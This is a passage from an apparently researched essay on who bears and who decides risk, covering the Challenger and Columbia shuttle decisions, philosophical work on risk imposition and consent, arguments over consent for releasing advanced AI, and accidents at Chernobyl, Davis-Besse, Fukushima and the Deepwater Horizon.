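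The ice did not cause the accident, and the commission agreed that Rockwell's warning about it had been ambiguous. The commission still criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. Aldrich had heard Rockwell's warning in person, so better communication might not have stopped the launch if the warning about the seals had been equally cautious.

### A veto without the evidence to use it

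On 3 April 1986 the Rogers Commission heard from four astronauts and the head of flight crew operations. Robert Crippen, who had flown on the shuttle four times, said that the commander and the pilot each give a formal "go" about nine minutes before launch. The countdown instructions require it, and he was sure that a "no go" would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

Dick Scobee, Challenger's commander, had used this kind of authority during preparations for the same mission, when the hatch was giving trouble and he got the inspection he asked for. But Crippen said a commander "is only as good as the data base that he's working with". Scobee and his pilot had a formal veto, but it was of little use without the information they needed to exercise it. Some nuclear plant operators have been in much the same position.

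Paul Weitz, the deputy chief of the astronaut office, testified that his office had known of no concern about the O-rings, let alone about the effect of cold on them. He had attended the 9 a.m. management meeting on launch day, where nobody raised the issue. The crew's briefing that morning covered the temperature and the ice on the pad, but nobody told them of any concern about what the cold might do to the shuttle, according to the commission's account as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). The commission also thought someone should have warned the crew that the route to the emergency escape baskets was slippery with ice.

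NASA kept crews out of the readiness reviews on purpose. The crews were busy training, and in the last week they stayed away from large groups to avoid catching colds. Other people attended and told them what mattered. Neil Armstrong, the commission's vice chairman, pointed out that anyone who passes on information also filters it. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, said that people probably wouldn't tell a crew about a problem it could do nothing about, unless someone had called the problem serious.

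One astronaut, Crippen, had heard about the seals. He represented the crews at the readiness review after the cold flight of January 1985, where Marshall reported the leak and called it an acceptable risk, partly because the joint had a second ring. Crippen didn't think it was much of a problem. He told the commission that he would have taken the leak much more seriously if he had known that the joint flexed and that NASA no longer counted the second ring as a backup.

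The Challenger case counts against the argument that people in danger will examine the evidence more carefully. The astronauts had the strongest motive to find the flaw, but Weitz said that his office, with 91 astronauts, didn't have enough people to follow every engineering board. An outsider looking into the joint would also have had to recognize that the paperwork misclassified it.

The astronauts could act on a risk when they were told about it. In 1984, the day before Henry Hartsfield was due to command a mission, engineers found that a fault in one electronic box could prevent the boosters from separating. The chance of this was very low, and the shuttle had already flown 11 times with the flaw. Hartsfield's superiors asked him whether to accept the risk or wait a day while engineers tested a software patch. He and his crew chose to wait, and the programme agreed.

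Because the patch already existed, the delay was only a day, and managers who weren't flying might well have made the same choice. Hartsfield was also telling a commission investigating the system's failure how it was supposed to work. Even so, his crew and Scobee's were about equally exposed and had much the same authority, and the difference was that someone had explained the fault to Hartsfield.

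### Did the managers gamble?

One explanation of the Challenger launch is that managers who were in no physical danger gambled with the lives of the crew. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the general theory behind this explanation, the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers under competitive pressure break the law when they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty. For Challenger, the gain would have been keeping to the schedule and satisfying a customer, and the moral hazard would have been severe.

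The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, she argued that the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the boosters had together come to see the joints as an acceptable risk. She called this process the normalisation of deviance, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how it worked. Engineers found damage after a flight, worked out the cause and applied a fix, such as heat-resistant putty. The next shuttle came home safely, so the fix seemed to work. After several rounds, damage that would once have alarmed everybody had become routine.

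Several facts support the gambling explanation. The commission found that Thiokol gave way to please a customer. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986, and Young said that even a little more than the 1985 rate would have been pushing it. Boisjoly felt that his managers were under a lot of pressure. Lund changed his position within half an hour, although nobody had produced new data about cold joints.

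But Mulloy and Hardy seem to have believed that the joint would seal, whereas a gambler knows he is taking a chance. Hardy also told everyone on the line that he wouldn't launch if Thiokol said no, which would be odd if he was determined to launch whatever the risk. The immediate gain was also small, because in the first call Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. A selfish manager would have been foolish to risk an accident and his own career to save a few hours.

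The calculating explanation is more plausible if Mulloy wanted to avoid a permanent rule rather than a one-day delay, because a 53°F limit could have kept the shuttle on the ground for much of the winter. He and Hardy also testified about what they had believed only after seven people had died, when both had good reason to present the decision as an honest mistake.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better. Mulloy waived the constraint six times, apparently without much argument. Boisjoly, the most determined opponent of the launch the night before, testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions because tests showed that the second ring would hold in the first moments after ignition. Crippen's reaction at the 1985 review also fits, because he was among those at risk and had nothing to gain from playing down a leak.

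Her explanation is weaker for the night before the launch. The engineers had accepted damaged seals within the range of temperatures they knew, but they refused to accept them at 26°F, and so no longer agreed with the managers about the risk. Years of shared reassurance help explain why the engineers had so little data to meet a heavy burden of proof, and why Mulloy thought he didn't need to tell Aldrich. They don't explain why Lund gave in, which he probably did to keep a customer happy.

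The two explanations call for different remedies. A seat on the shuttle would have changed Mulloy's mind if he knew the odds and didn't care, but if he sincerely thought the risk was tiny, he might have boarded as calmly as the crew did. A supporter of shared danger can answer that a man about to fly would have insisted on seeing the trend in the data, which Bunn says was obvious once someone had put the data together. This is a good reply for Mulloy, because he had access that the astronauts lacked.

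### Astronauts in management

The Rogers Commission noted in its recommendations that NASA seemed to have moved away from its 1960s and 1970s practice of putting astronauts in management jobs. Those astronauts had brought "flight experience and a keen appreciation of operations and flight safety". The commission also asked for a safety panel with a member from the astronaut office, and for a separate safety organisation whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

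NASA moved quickly. By July 1986, when it published *Actions to Implement the Recommendations*, the former astronaut Richard Truly was in charge of space flight at headquarters, and Crippen was leading a group that would propose a new management structure for the shuttle.

NASA's follow-up report a year later, *Implementation of the Recommendations*, listed Crippen as deputy director for shuttle operations, based at Kennedy, with final authority to commit to a launch. Nine other current or former astronauts held senior management positions. The astronaut Bryan O'Connor chaired the new safety panel, whose other members were a flight director, a mission manager and a test director. The commission had suggested that the panel report to the shuttle programme manager, but NASA had it report to the agency's head of safety to make it more independent.

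NASA also changed who had to be told what:

- Only the director of the shuttle programme could now waive a launch constraint, so a project manager such as Mulloy could no longer do it alone.
- Contractors had to confirm in writing, on the day before launch, that they were still ready.
- The head of flight crew operations had to certify that the crew had no unresolved concerns about the mission or the hardware.
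- The commander or a representative would attend the readiness review.
- Safety staff would take part in the main meetings before a launch, and NASA would keep minutes.

The reform gave the final approval to Crippen, who would be safe on the ground but had faced the danger before and knew many of the people who would face it next. He could also demand answers from everyone below him. His concern for former colleagues may have mattered as much as his technical knowledge, but we can't separate the two from a single appointment. Chief executives seem to protect their hometowns in a similar way.

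Flight experience had limits too. Crippen attended the 1985 review where Marshall described the leak as acceptable, and he did not object. The new rules about waivers and signatures addressed that failure more directly than choosing an astronaut did, because they made it harder for a project manager to settle a serious problem without telling anyone above him.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers who studied the film were worried and asked for military help in photographing the wing in orbit. Mission managers did not think the foam could have done serious harm, and they stopped the request. Mission control emailed the commander and pilot about the strike and assured them that it was no concern for their return. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing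 all seven people aboard.

The Columbia investigation board devoted a chapter of its report to the accident's resemblance to Challenger, and Vaughan summarises its findings in *System Effects*. NASA treated the shuttle as a proven vehicle although it was still experimental, and something unexpected happened to many of its parts on every mission. Because anomalies were normal, neither the eroded O-rings nor the foam looked like a signal of danger. The board traced both accidents partly to decisions that made sense to the managers and engineers who made them.

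The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's explanation fairly strongly. After Challenger, NASA replaced its administrator, the director of Marshall and the managers of the shuttle and booster projects there. If a few reckless individuals had been the problem, removing them should have solved it. Seventeen years later, different managers made a similar mistake about a different part. But the pressure to keep to a schedule also remained after the personnel changes, so the second accident doesn't rule out the possibility that managers knowingly took risks to meet it.

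It also shows how little the reform guaranteed. O'Connor, the astronaut who had chaired the safety panel, was by then in charge of safety for all of NASA, and the engineers still didn't get the pictures they had asked for.

The crew again had authority that they lacked the information to use. Crippen had testified in 1986 that a crew could delay its return to Earth whenever it chose. Columbia's commander knew more about the foam than Scobee had known about the seals, but the email gave him the managers' conclusion without the engineers' doubts, much as Marshall had given Crippen a reassuring summary of the leak in 1985. Waiting in orbit would have given engineers time to look for a way to repair the wing or rescue the crew, though only until supplies ran out.

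Both accidents show a difficulty with giving such decisions to the people who know most. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, the best-informed people disagreed. Mulloy and Hardy knew the boosters well and had seen the same charts as Boisjoly, so NASA could not have decided whom to believe by asking who knew most. During Columbia's flight in 2003, nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged the wing. The engineers suspected serious damage but couldn't prove it without the photographs their managers had refused.

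Giving engineers the power to stop a launch can be expensive, because some of their worries will turn out to be groundless. Letting them order an inspection costs much less, and the Columbia engineers had asked only for that.

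## The view that the exposed must have a say, whoever decides

Suppose Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager who argued against delaying Challenger, had understood all of the engineers' doubts and shared the danger by joining the crew. The astronauts had never agreed to fly with seals that cold, because nobody had asked them, so on the third view he would still have had no right to launch.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a simpler case. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, and a canal bridge ahead has begun to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You refuse, even though the driver would die too and so there is no moral hazard.

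Häggström writes only that the driver "has the courtesy to ask", which leaves open whether he has a duty to. The 1% jump doesn't help settle this because a passenger with 40 years left would lose 146 days of life on average to save five minutes, which is a very bad trade. A jump that saved an hour and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be a better test, because that passenger would lose about 21 minutes on average. Some people would accept and others would refuse, and both could be reasonable. The driver can't tell from his own willingness to jump which kind of passenger he has, so he needs to ask.

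Hansson also argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if someone risks a life to earn himself a fortune, it matters morally whether the life is his own or another person's. A driver alone in his cab takes a risk only for himself, but if he has passengers he also imposes a risk on them, and his willingness to risk his own life doesn't entitle him to risk theirs.

### When nothing goes wrong

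If the driver jumps without asking and lands safely, it isn't obvious what the passengers have lost. Someone who judges actions purely by their results would say that he did nothing wrong. Hansson's counterexample is an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. If it holds, her decision was right judged by the result, which few people would accept. Judging by results also doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand.

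*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out a middle position held by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a toxin in workplace air makes a quarter of the men who breathe it seriously ill. Each man either has the traits that make him vulnerable or doesn't, so the 25% figure describes the group, and the risk by itself does no harm to a man who was never going to fall ill. Perry still thinks exposing him can infringe his rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in their health itself.

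Steigleder agrees that imposing a risk on someone can infringe their rights. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to relevant harm without sufficient reasons, but also a limited right to do things that endanger others, without which nobody could drive through a town. That limit is hard to find. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a rights theory could ignore probabilities below some threshold, since the same tradition holds that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights.

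### Why patients can consent and populations can't

Doctors have a well-developed way of getting permission to impose risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains the term as consent given voluntarily by someone who is informed and capable of deciding. A surgeon can explain an operation to a patient, who can refuse it. The same approach worked for Henry Hartsfield's shuttle crew in 1984, when managers described a fault to a handful of astronauts and accepted their choice to wait.

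Hansson argues that informed consent in medicine doesn't carry over to large projects. A patient's refusal is final. If everyone a dam might affect had the same power, a single refusal would stop the dam. By the same principle, you could stop your neighbour from driving in your town, and he could stop you from heating your house with coal. But if people have anything less than a veto, some will face the danger after saying no. Häggström reports that Hansson would not call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

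Requiring consent also raises practical problems. Nobody can list everyone a factory's fumes might reach. And people are usually asked for consent late, when they can only accept or reject a finished plan, although they might have preferred a different one. Hansson thinks it matters more that they take part while the alternatives are still open. He would reserve informed consent for a company's dealings with individuals, such as its customers and employees.

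Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know what place they would have in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two well-known answers. John Rawls thought they would choose the society in which the worst position is as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the best average, weighting each position by the share of people in it. So even people who didn't know their place might not reach a decision that everyone accepts, and people in a real town already know who lives beside the plant.

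### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. He then asks when that right should give way, and tests five conditions in turn:

1. Somebody's benefit outweighs the risk.
2. The exposed person's own benefit outweighs it.
3. Condition 2 holds, or several people run the same risk under a system whose benefits to her outweigh it.
4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.
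5. That system is also equitable.

The first condition would allow a company to endanger one person for another's profit. Hansson illustrates the problem with the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The only competent repairman has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. If the managers vent the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. On average, 0.9 people would die if the repairman went in and 10 if the managers vented the gas. Hansson still thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

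The second condition is too strict, because it would let you forbid a stranger from driving on the grounds that it is of no use to you. The third allows traffic, because you may drive too and everyone gains, but it covers only cases where people expose each other to the same risk.

The fourth condition allows exchanges of different risks. Suppose you live near a factory whose product you never use, and someone who does use it lives near a distant factory that makes a product you use. Each of you bears a small risk for the other's benefit. But this condition would also permit a society in which a protected class leaves all the dangerous work to people who are barely better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds the fifth, which entitles the exposed person to a fair share of the advantages.

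The fifth condition requires a developer to justify exposing each particular person, not just to show that a project's total benefits exceed its total risks. This is a good answer to the problem with the "society" row in the launch example, where a large enough gain for some people could outweigh anyone else's death.

The proposal has gaps, though, and Hansson calls it preliminary. Like the three-party model, it leaves open what counts as fair. It also protects the exposed person's interests without giving her a say, since nobody has to consult her. A benevolent planner could satisfy all of it in secret, provided that he judged correctly what was to her advantage.

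It also works best for small, frequent risks, which tend to even out over a lifetime. An exchange of risks can't compensate anyone if everyone dies, and Hansson says that some extreme events, such as nuclear war, could never be levelled out across other decisions.

### Taking part in the decision

Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, discusses dams, factories and other projects in poor countries, where the people with most control over a decision often have less to lose from it than the people it affects. His argument for asking the people affected is that reasonable people differ in how much they mind a bad outcome, even when they agree about the odds.

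In one of his examples, a rescuer can save a choking man by kicking down a neighbour's door or by blowing it open with explosives, which is easier but has a small chance of burning the house down. The average loss to the neighbour could be the same either way. But the neighbour may care far more about losing his house than the average reflects, and a rescuer who ignores this makes a choice that the neighbour would have rejected.

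Jonker concludes that people have reason to take part in a decision to the extent that it puts them at risk, they can practicably take part, and their participation would make the decision respond properly to their attitude to risk. He calls this the Participation Principle. It gives people less than a veto, and he leaves open what counts as adequate participation.

A decision-maker can't avoid the problem by finding out what people want. People who are afraid of losing a job or a grant may claim to mind danger less than they do. Some projects also change the people they affect. A farmer who moves to a factory town may come to see risk differently, so his earlier preferences are a poor guide.

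Where people can't take part, Jonker uses a rule he calls the Vulnerability Veto, which requires the decision-maker, other things being equal, to choose the option that puts less risk on the most vulnerable people. This helps when two plans have the same expected benefits, but it doesn't say what to do when the riskier plan has much greater expected benefits.

### Risks to everyone

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, faced the most extreme form of the problem. Some uncertainty remained about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, though most of them thought it very unlikely. Three of them studied the question more closely. The first test went ahead in July 1945, and Häggström notes that the three physicists' report, dated 1946, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable".

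The physicists would have died with everyone else, and nobody knew more about the danger than they did, so they satisfied the first two views about as well as anyone could. The project also answered to an elected president, so their government could claim to represent the American public. But the public didn't know that the bomb existed, and most of the people at risk lived in other countries.

Häggström sees a similar decision in the release of advanced AI. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he compared the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the taxi driver. He thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has: nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

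The second difference is less clear than the others. Both the possible loss and the possible gain are far greater, and the break-even probability depends on their ratio. The driver offers five minutes against perhaps 40 years of life. A model that helped to cure major diseases would offer much more for each life at risk. The unknown probability and the lack of permission support Häggström's conclusion more strongly.

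He accepts that individual informed consent is the wrong standard, and cites work on geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) as perhaps the closest comparison. He asks instead for collective consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. "At present, we have none of this," he wrote in August 2025. He adds that AI companies expect to transform work and most of society even if nothing goes wrong, so the public has a claim to a say whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

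### The Faust parameter

If people had a vote, they would need some idea of how much risk to accept. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, said he might accept a risk as high as 2%. He called this figure his "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* and explained it in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions".

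Häggström describes the figure as the extinction risk that Aaronson would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson's bargain was slightly different, because it guaranteed the answers if humanity survived, whereas AI development offers only a chance of them. Some readers also mistook the 2% for a forecast. Aaronson went on to make a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the probability that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. In a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that "the least I can do is update", so he may no longer hold either figure.

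By the usual standards for hazardous technology, 2% is very high. Hansson reports that the most common limits for treating a risk of death as a minor concern are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 2% risk of extinction exposes each person to a risk 200 times as high as one in 10,000. People accept larger risks in return for something they want, but few would value answers to the great questions as highly as Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, does. He can decide what risk he would accept for himself, but his figure does not bind other people.

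Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small, though he gives no figure of his own. He judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages, without offering a calculation. Calculating average deaths suggests a very strict limit, since even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he doesn't rest his case on this calculation, because philosophers have never agreed on whether multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is sound.

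He also warns against applying the Faust parameter to each release separately. If Altman may take a 2% risk with one model, he may presumably take it again with the next, and so may his competitors. When each of *n* independent releases has a probability *p* of ending the world, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each release carries a 2% risk, ten releases carry a total risk of 18%. The total first passes one half at the 35th release, when it reaches 50.7%. To keep the total for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

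The calculation assumes that the risks of each release are independent, which they probably aren't. If the danger comes from one flaw that all the models share, and the first release would have exposed it, the total risk could stay close to 2%. A long run of safe releases would also be some evidence that the next similar one is safe. But later models are more capable, so their risk could be higher than 2%. The warning still holds, because a person who would accept a total risk of 2% hasn't agreed to 2% for every release.

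### The case for going ahead without a vote

Not building advanced AI may also lead to deaths. Aaronson thought the AI race was about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, and perhaps more likely. He also thought that even without AI, the risk of existential catastrophe this century was well above 2%, from causes such as nuclear war and climate change. He favoured continuing AI development "with extreme caution".

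About 60 million people die each year. If, for example, advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in six million preventable deaths. That is 0.075% of the world's population, so a year's delay would save lives on average only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A year of safety research might well achieve that if the risk is 10%, but no amount of research could if the risk is one in 100,000. This calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make delay much easier to justify.

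Patients who would die without a new treatment are exposed too, to the consequences of not building. A veto for cautious people would impose that loss on the patients without their consent. This is a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but it's also a reason to ask the patients along with everyone else, since a company's executives have no special knowledge of how much risk the patients or the cautious people would accept.

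Another objection is that people already have a say through their governments. Voters rarely decide on a particular technology, but they elect representatives who can regulate it or leave it alone, and leaving it alone is also a decision. A reader of Häggström's newsletter made a related objection, that most decisions in history were made without consent or a vote, but still thought a vote worth fighting for.

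This is reasonable for a reactor or a dam whose dangers mostly stay within one country, but weaker for a technology that could kill people everywhere. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and the American government answers to only about 4% of the world's population. Representatives also have to be told about a danger before they can speak for their voters on it. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore had the authority to protect Challenger's crew but did not use it because neither had heard about the problem with the seals.

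Representatives may also want different things than their voters do. Häggström believes that a "silent majority", at least in the West, would support slowing the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He cites two press reports on polls, a 2023 Vox article about Americans' opposition to AI smarter than humans and a February 2025 Time article reporting that the British public wanted stricter AI rules than its government did. The British result counts against the idea that the government was already speaking for the people at risk.

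Häggström doesn't give the wording of the questions or the size of the samples, and both can change a result considerably. Support for stricter rules also doesn't show how much risk people would accept, because someone with a Faust parameter of 2% could want such rules as much as someone who would accept no risk. To measure that, a pollster would have to state the probability of catastrophe and the possible benefits, and experts disagree about both.

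## Accidents with and without a risk split: nuclear plants, an oil rig and a submersible

If the risk split causes accidents, they should be more common where the people who decide are out of danger. Challenger had a split, but a single case can't show whether the split caused the accident. Five other cases allow a rough comparison. At the Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima nuclear plants, people in distant offices made decisions whose risks fell mostly on workers and neighbours. Several managers were aboard the Deepwater Horizon oil rig when it exploded, and the man who designed the submersible Titan was piloting it when it imploded.

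### Chernobyl's control rods

On 26 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing a turbine generator when a power surge destroyed the reactor. By August the Soviet authorities had reported 31 deaths and 203 cases of acute radiation sickness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, and had evacuated 135,000 people.

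In 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident on the operators, who they said had broken a series of safety rules. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised this judgement in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), largely because of a control rod flaw that the Soviet experts had not mentioned.

Control rods absorb neutrons, which slows the reaction. Most of the rods in this type of reactor had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators pulled a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely. If nearly all of them were at the top when somebody pressed the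 emergency button, the shutdown system could raise the power before lowering it.

Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief design engineer told every plant with this type of reactor about it. He promised a design change but never made it. He also recommended a limit on the number of rods that operators could pull all the way out, but nobody added it to the operating instructions. The IAEA group found that people had apparently assumed the effect would matter only in conditions that would never occur.

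So the plants did receive a warning, but nobody turned it into a rule for the control room. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer supervising the test that night, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documents contained no mention that the emergency system could work in reverse when few rods were in the core. He had an interest in blaming the designers, but the IAEA group broadly agreed with him on this point.

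The operators did have a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought it was meant to keep the power even across a very large reactor. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. The operators let the number fall below the minimum and probably didn't know its value during the critical part of the test. They also couldn't get the power back up to the planned 700 megawatts, so they ran the test at 200 and changed the procedure on the spot. The IAEA group still called their critical actions "most ill judged".

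Two groups therefore made decisions that led to the accident, and only the operators were in immediate danger. Dyatlov and his staff had a strong reason to stop, since they were in the same building as the reactor. But they presumably believed they could shut it down at any moment, and being at risk themselves gave them no way to learn that they were wrong.

The designers' inaction fits the argument for shared danger better. A Soviet state commission, whose report the IAEA group reprinted, complained that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it kept electricity flowing instead of by how safely it stopped the reactor. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced the main technical fixes, including a change that kept the rods from rising all the way out. The designers had known what to do and might have done it sooner if they had lived beside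 the plant, though even people who live close to a danger have little reason to fear it if they think it will never arise.

### A postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the owner of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant about 21 miles from Toledo, Ohio, had to decide whether to shut down the reactor and look for cracks. The suspect parts were the nozzles that carry the control-rod drives through the lid of the reactor vessel. Every other American plant of similar design had already found cracks in its nozzles, according to a report published by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

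The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. Staff at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the company had not justified running the plant past 31 December 2001. Samuel Collins, who headed the commission's reactor office, prepared an order to shut it down by that date, on the grounds that "a potentially hazardous condition exists".

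FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February. NIRS reported at the time that workers then examined the lid and found a cavity 6 inches deep in steel 6½ inches thick. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the damage in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) as the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

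FirstEnergy asked for the delay and gained from it, the NRC granted it, and the workers and neighbours were exposed to the risk. Nobody in the negotiation seems to have known about the cavity, although NRC staff suspected cracks. Corrosion that deep takes far longer than six weeks, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same damage. The delay only kept a badly weakened vessel in service for longer, and the vessel did not fail.

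The NRC's inspector general and its commissioners disagreed about why the agency gave way. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the inspector general reported that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were concerned about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He accepted part of one of the inspector general's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

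If the inspector general was right, the regulator put the owner's money ahead of other people's safety, whereas Meserve's account implies that the staff made a technical judgement with poor information. Meserve's account deserves some suspicion because he was defending his own agency. Neither account shows what the staff would have done if a shutdown had cost FirstEnergy nothing.

Either way, the case raises doubts about relying on representatives to speak for those in danger. The NRC exists to protect people like the plant's neighbours, and its staff had no share in FirstEnergy's profits. They had the power to stop the reactor and a good reason to do so, but they agreed to wait.

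### Fukushima and the courts

Before the Fukushima accident, executives at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had themselves seen a warning about the tsunami risk. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It based this on an earthquake risk assessment that the Japanese government had published in 2002. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the estimate instead of starting work on protection against a wave that high.

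The tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors. Forty-four people died, mostly sick and elderly patients whom the authorities had evacuated from a local hospital, and hydrogen explosions injured 13 others, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

TEPCO saved the cost of the work, at least for a time, while the plant's workers and the residents carried the risk. This clearly fits the definition of moral hazard, though the manager who doubted the alarming new estimate and asked outside experts to check it may have been acting in good faith. The review looks bad mainly because he put no interim protections in place while he waited.

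Japanese courts disagreed about how to judge Muto's decision. Public prosecutors declined to bring charges, so state-appointed lawyers prosecuted Muto, his superior Ichiro Takekuro and TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, seeking five-year prison sentences. A court acquitted all three in 2019. Newsday reports that the case against Katsumata ended when he died in October 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto, agreeing with the lower courts that nobody could have predicted the accident. This made the verdict final 14 years after the disaster (The Japan Times, 2025).

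TEPCO's shareholders had more success in court for a while. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion, in what Fortune (2022) called the first verdict against TEPCO executives. The judges found the tsunami estimate scientifically reliable. They called Muto's delay "unforgivable" because of its "extreme irrationality", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

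The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the government's assessment, but the assessment wasn't a strong enough basis for requiring rapid construction. The shareholders had by then raised their claim to 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan. They planned to appeal, and one of their lawyers, Hiroyuki Kawai, complained in IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* that by this reasoning nobody could ever be liable, because tsunami predictions are still uncertain.

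*The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, from Nippon.com, reports no later ruling in the shareholders' case. It reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine lawsuits by evacuees. High courts had ordered TEPCO to pay those evacuees damages but found the government not liable.

The shareholders' award would have gone to TEPCO, not to the people who lost their homes. None of the four could have paid a quarter of it, about $24 billion. Muto made his decision nearly 17 years before the High Court ruled on it, so in 2008 any fear he had of a lawsuit must have been faint.

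The courts' disagreement also makes it harder to identify the informed party. Muto had evidence of the danger, but he may not have believed the estimate, and two courts that examined it reached opposite conclusions about how seriously he should have taken it. Working in the plant's control room would have given him a stronger reason to investigate, but he might still have sent the matter to the engineers for review.

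### Managers aboard the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports 11 deaths, 17 injuries and serious environmental damage. BP was in charge of the well. Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of the crew.

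gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported from the hearings that BP's own representatives were aboard and on watch. Some BP executives were also aboard, and Fox News reported that they had come to celebrate the near completion of the well and the rig's seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day of work. The executives were in the living quarters just below the working deck when the gas came up.

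The rig's safety record may have been reassuring, but it mostly covered ordinary injuries such as falls and crushed fingers. A crew can avoid those injuries very well and still be close to a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas. Seven good years were weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, as were the shuttle's 24 successful flights.

Some of the decisions were made on shore. At 10:43 that morning, a young BP engineer emailed colleagues on the rig about a change to a key safety test, which caused confusion and argument aboard, according to The Wall Street Journal's *On Doomed Rig's Last Day, a Divisive Change of Plan* (2015). The people who carried out the test were on the rig, directly above the well. Transocean later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge because its workers had helped to botch the test, although its chief executive testified that the company had found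 no management failures, as the Jackson Free Press reported.

At least one man aboard seems to have seen the danger. After a meeting that morning between BP and Transocean staff, Jimmy Harrell of Transocean grumbled, "Well, I guess that's what we have those 'pinchers' for," according to a colleague's testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times (2010). He apparently meant the shear rams on the sea floor, the last resort for controlling the well. Harrell was as exposed as anybody, but he still went along with BP's plan. His company, like Thiokol before the Challenger launch, was dealing with an important customer.

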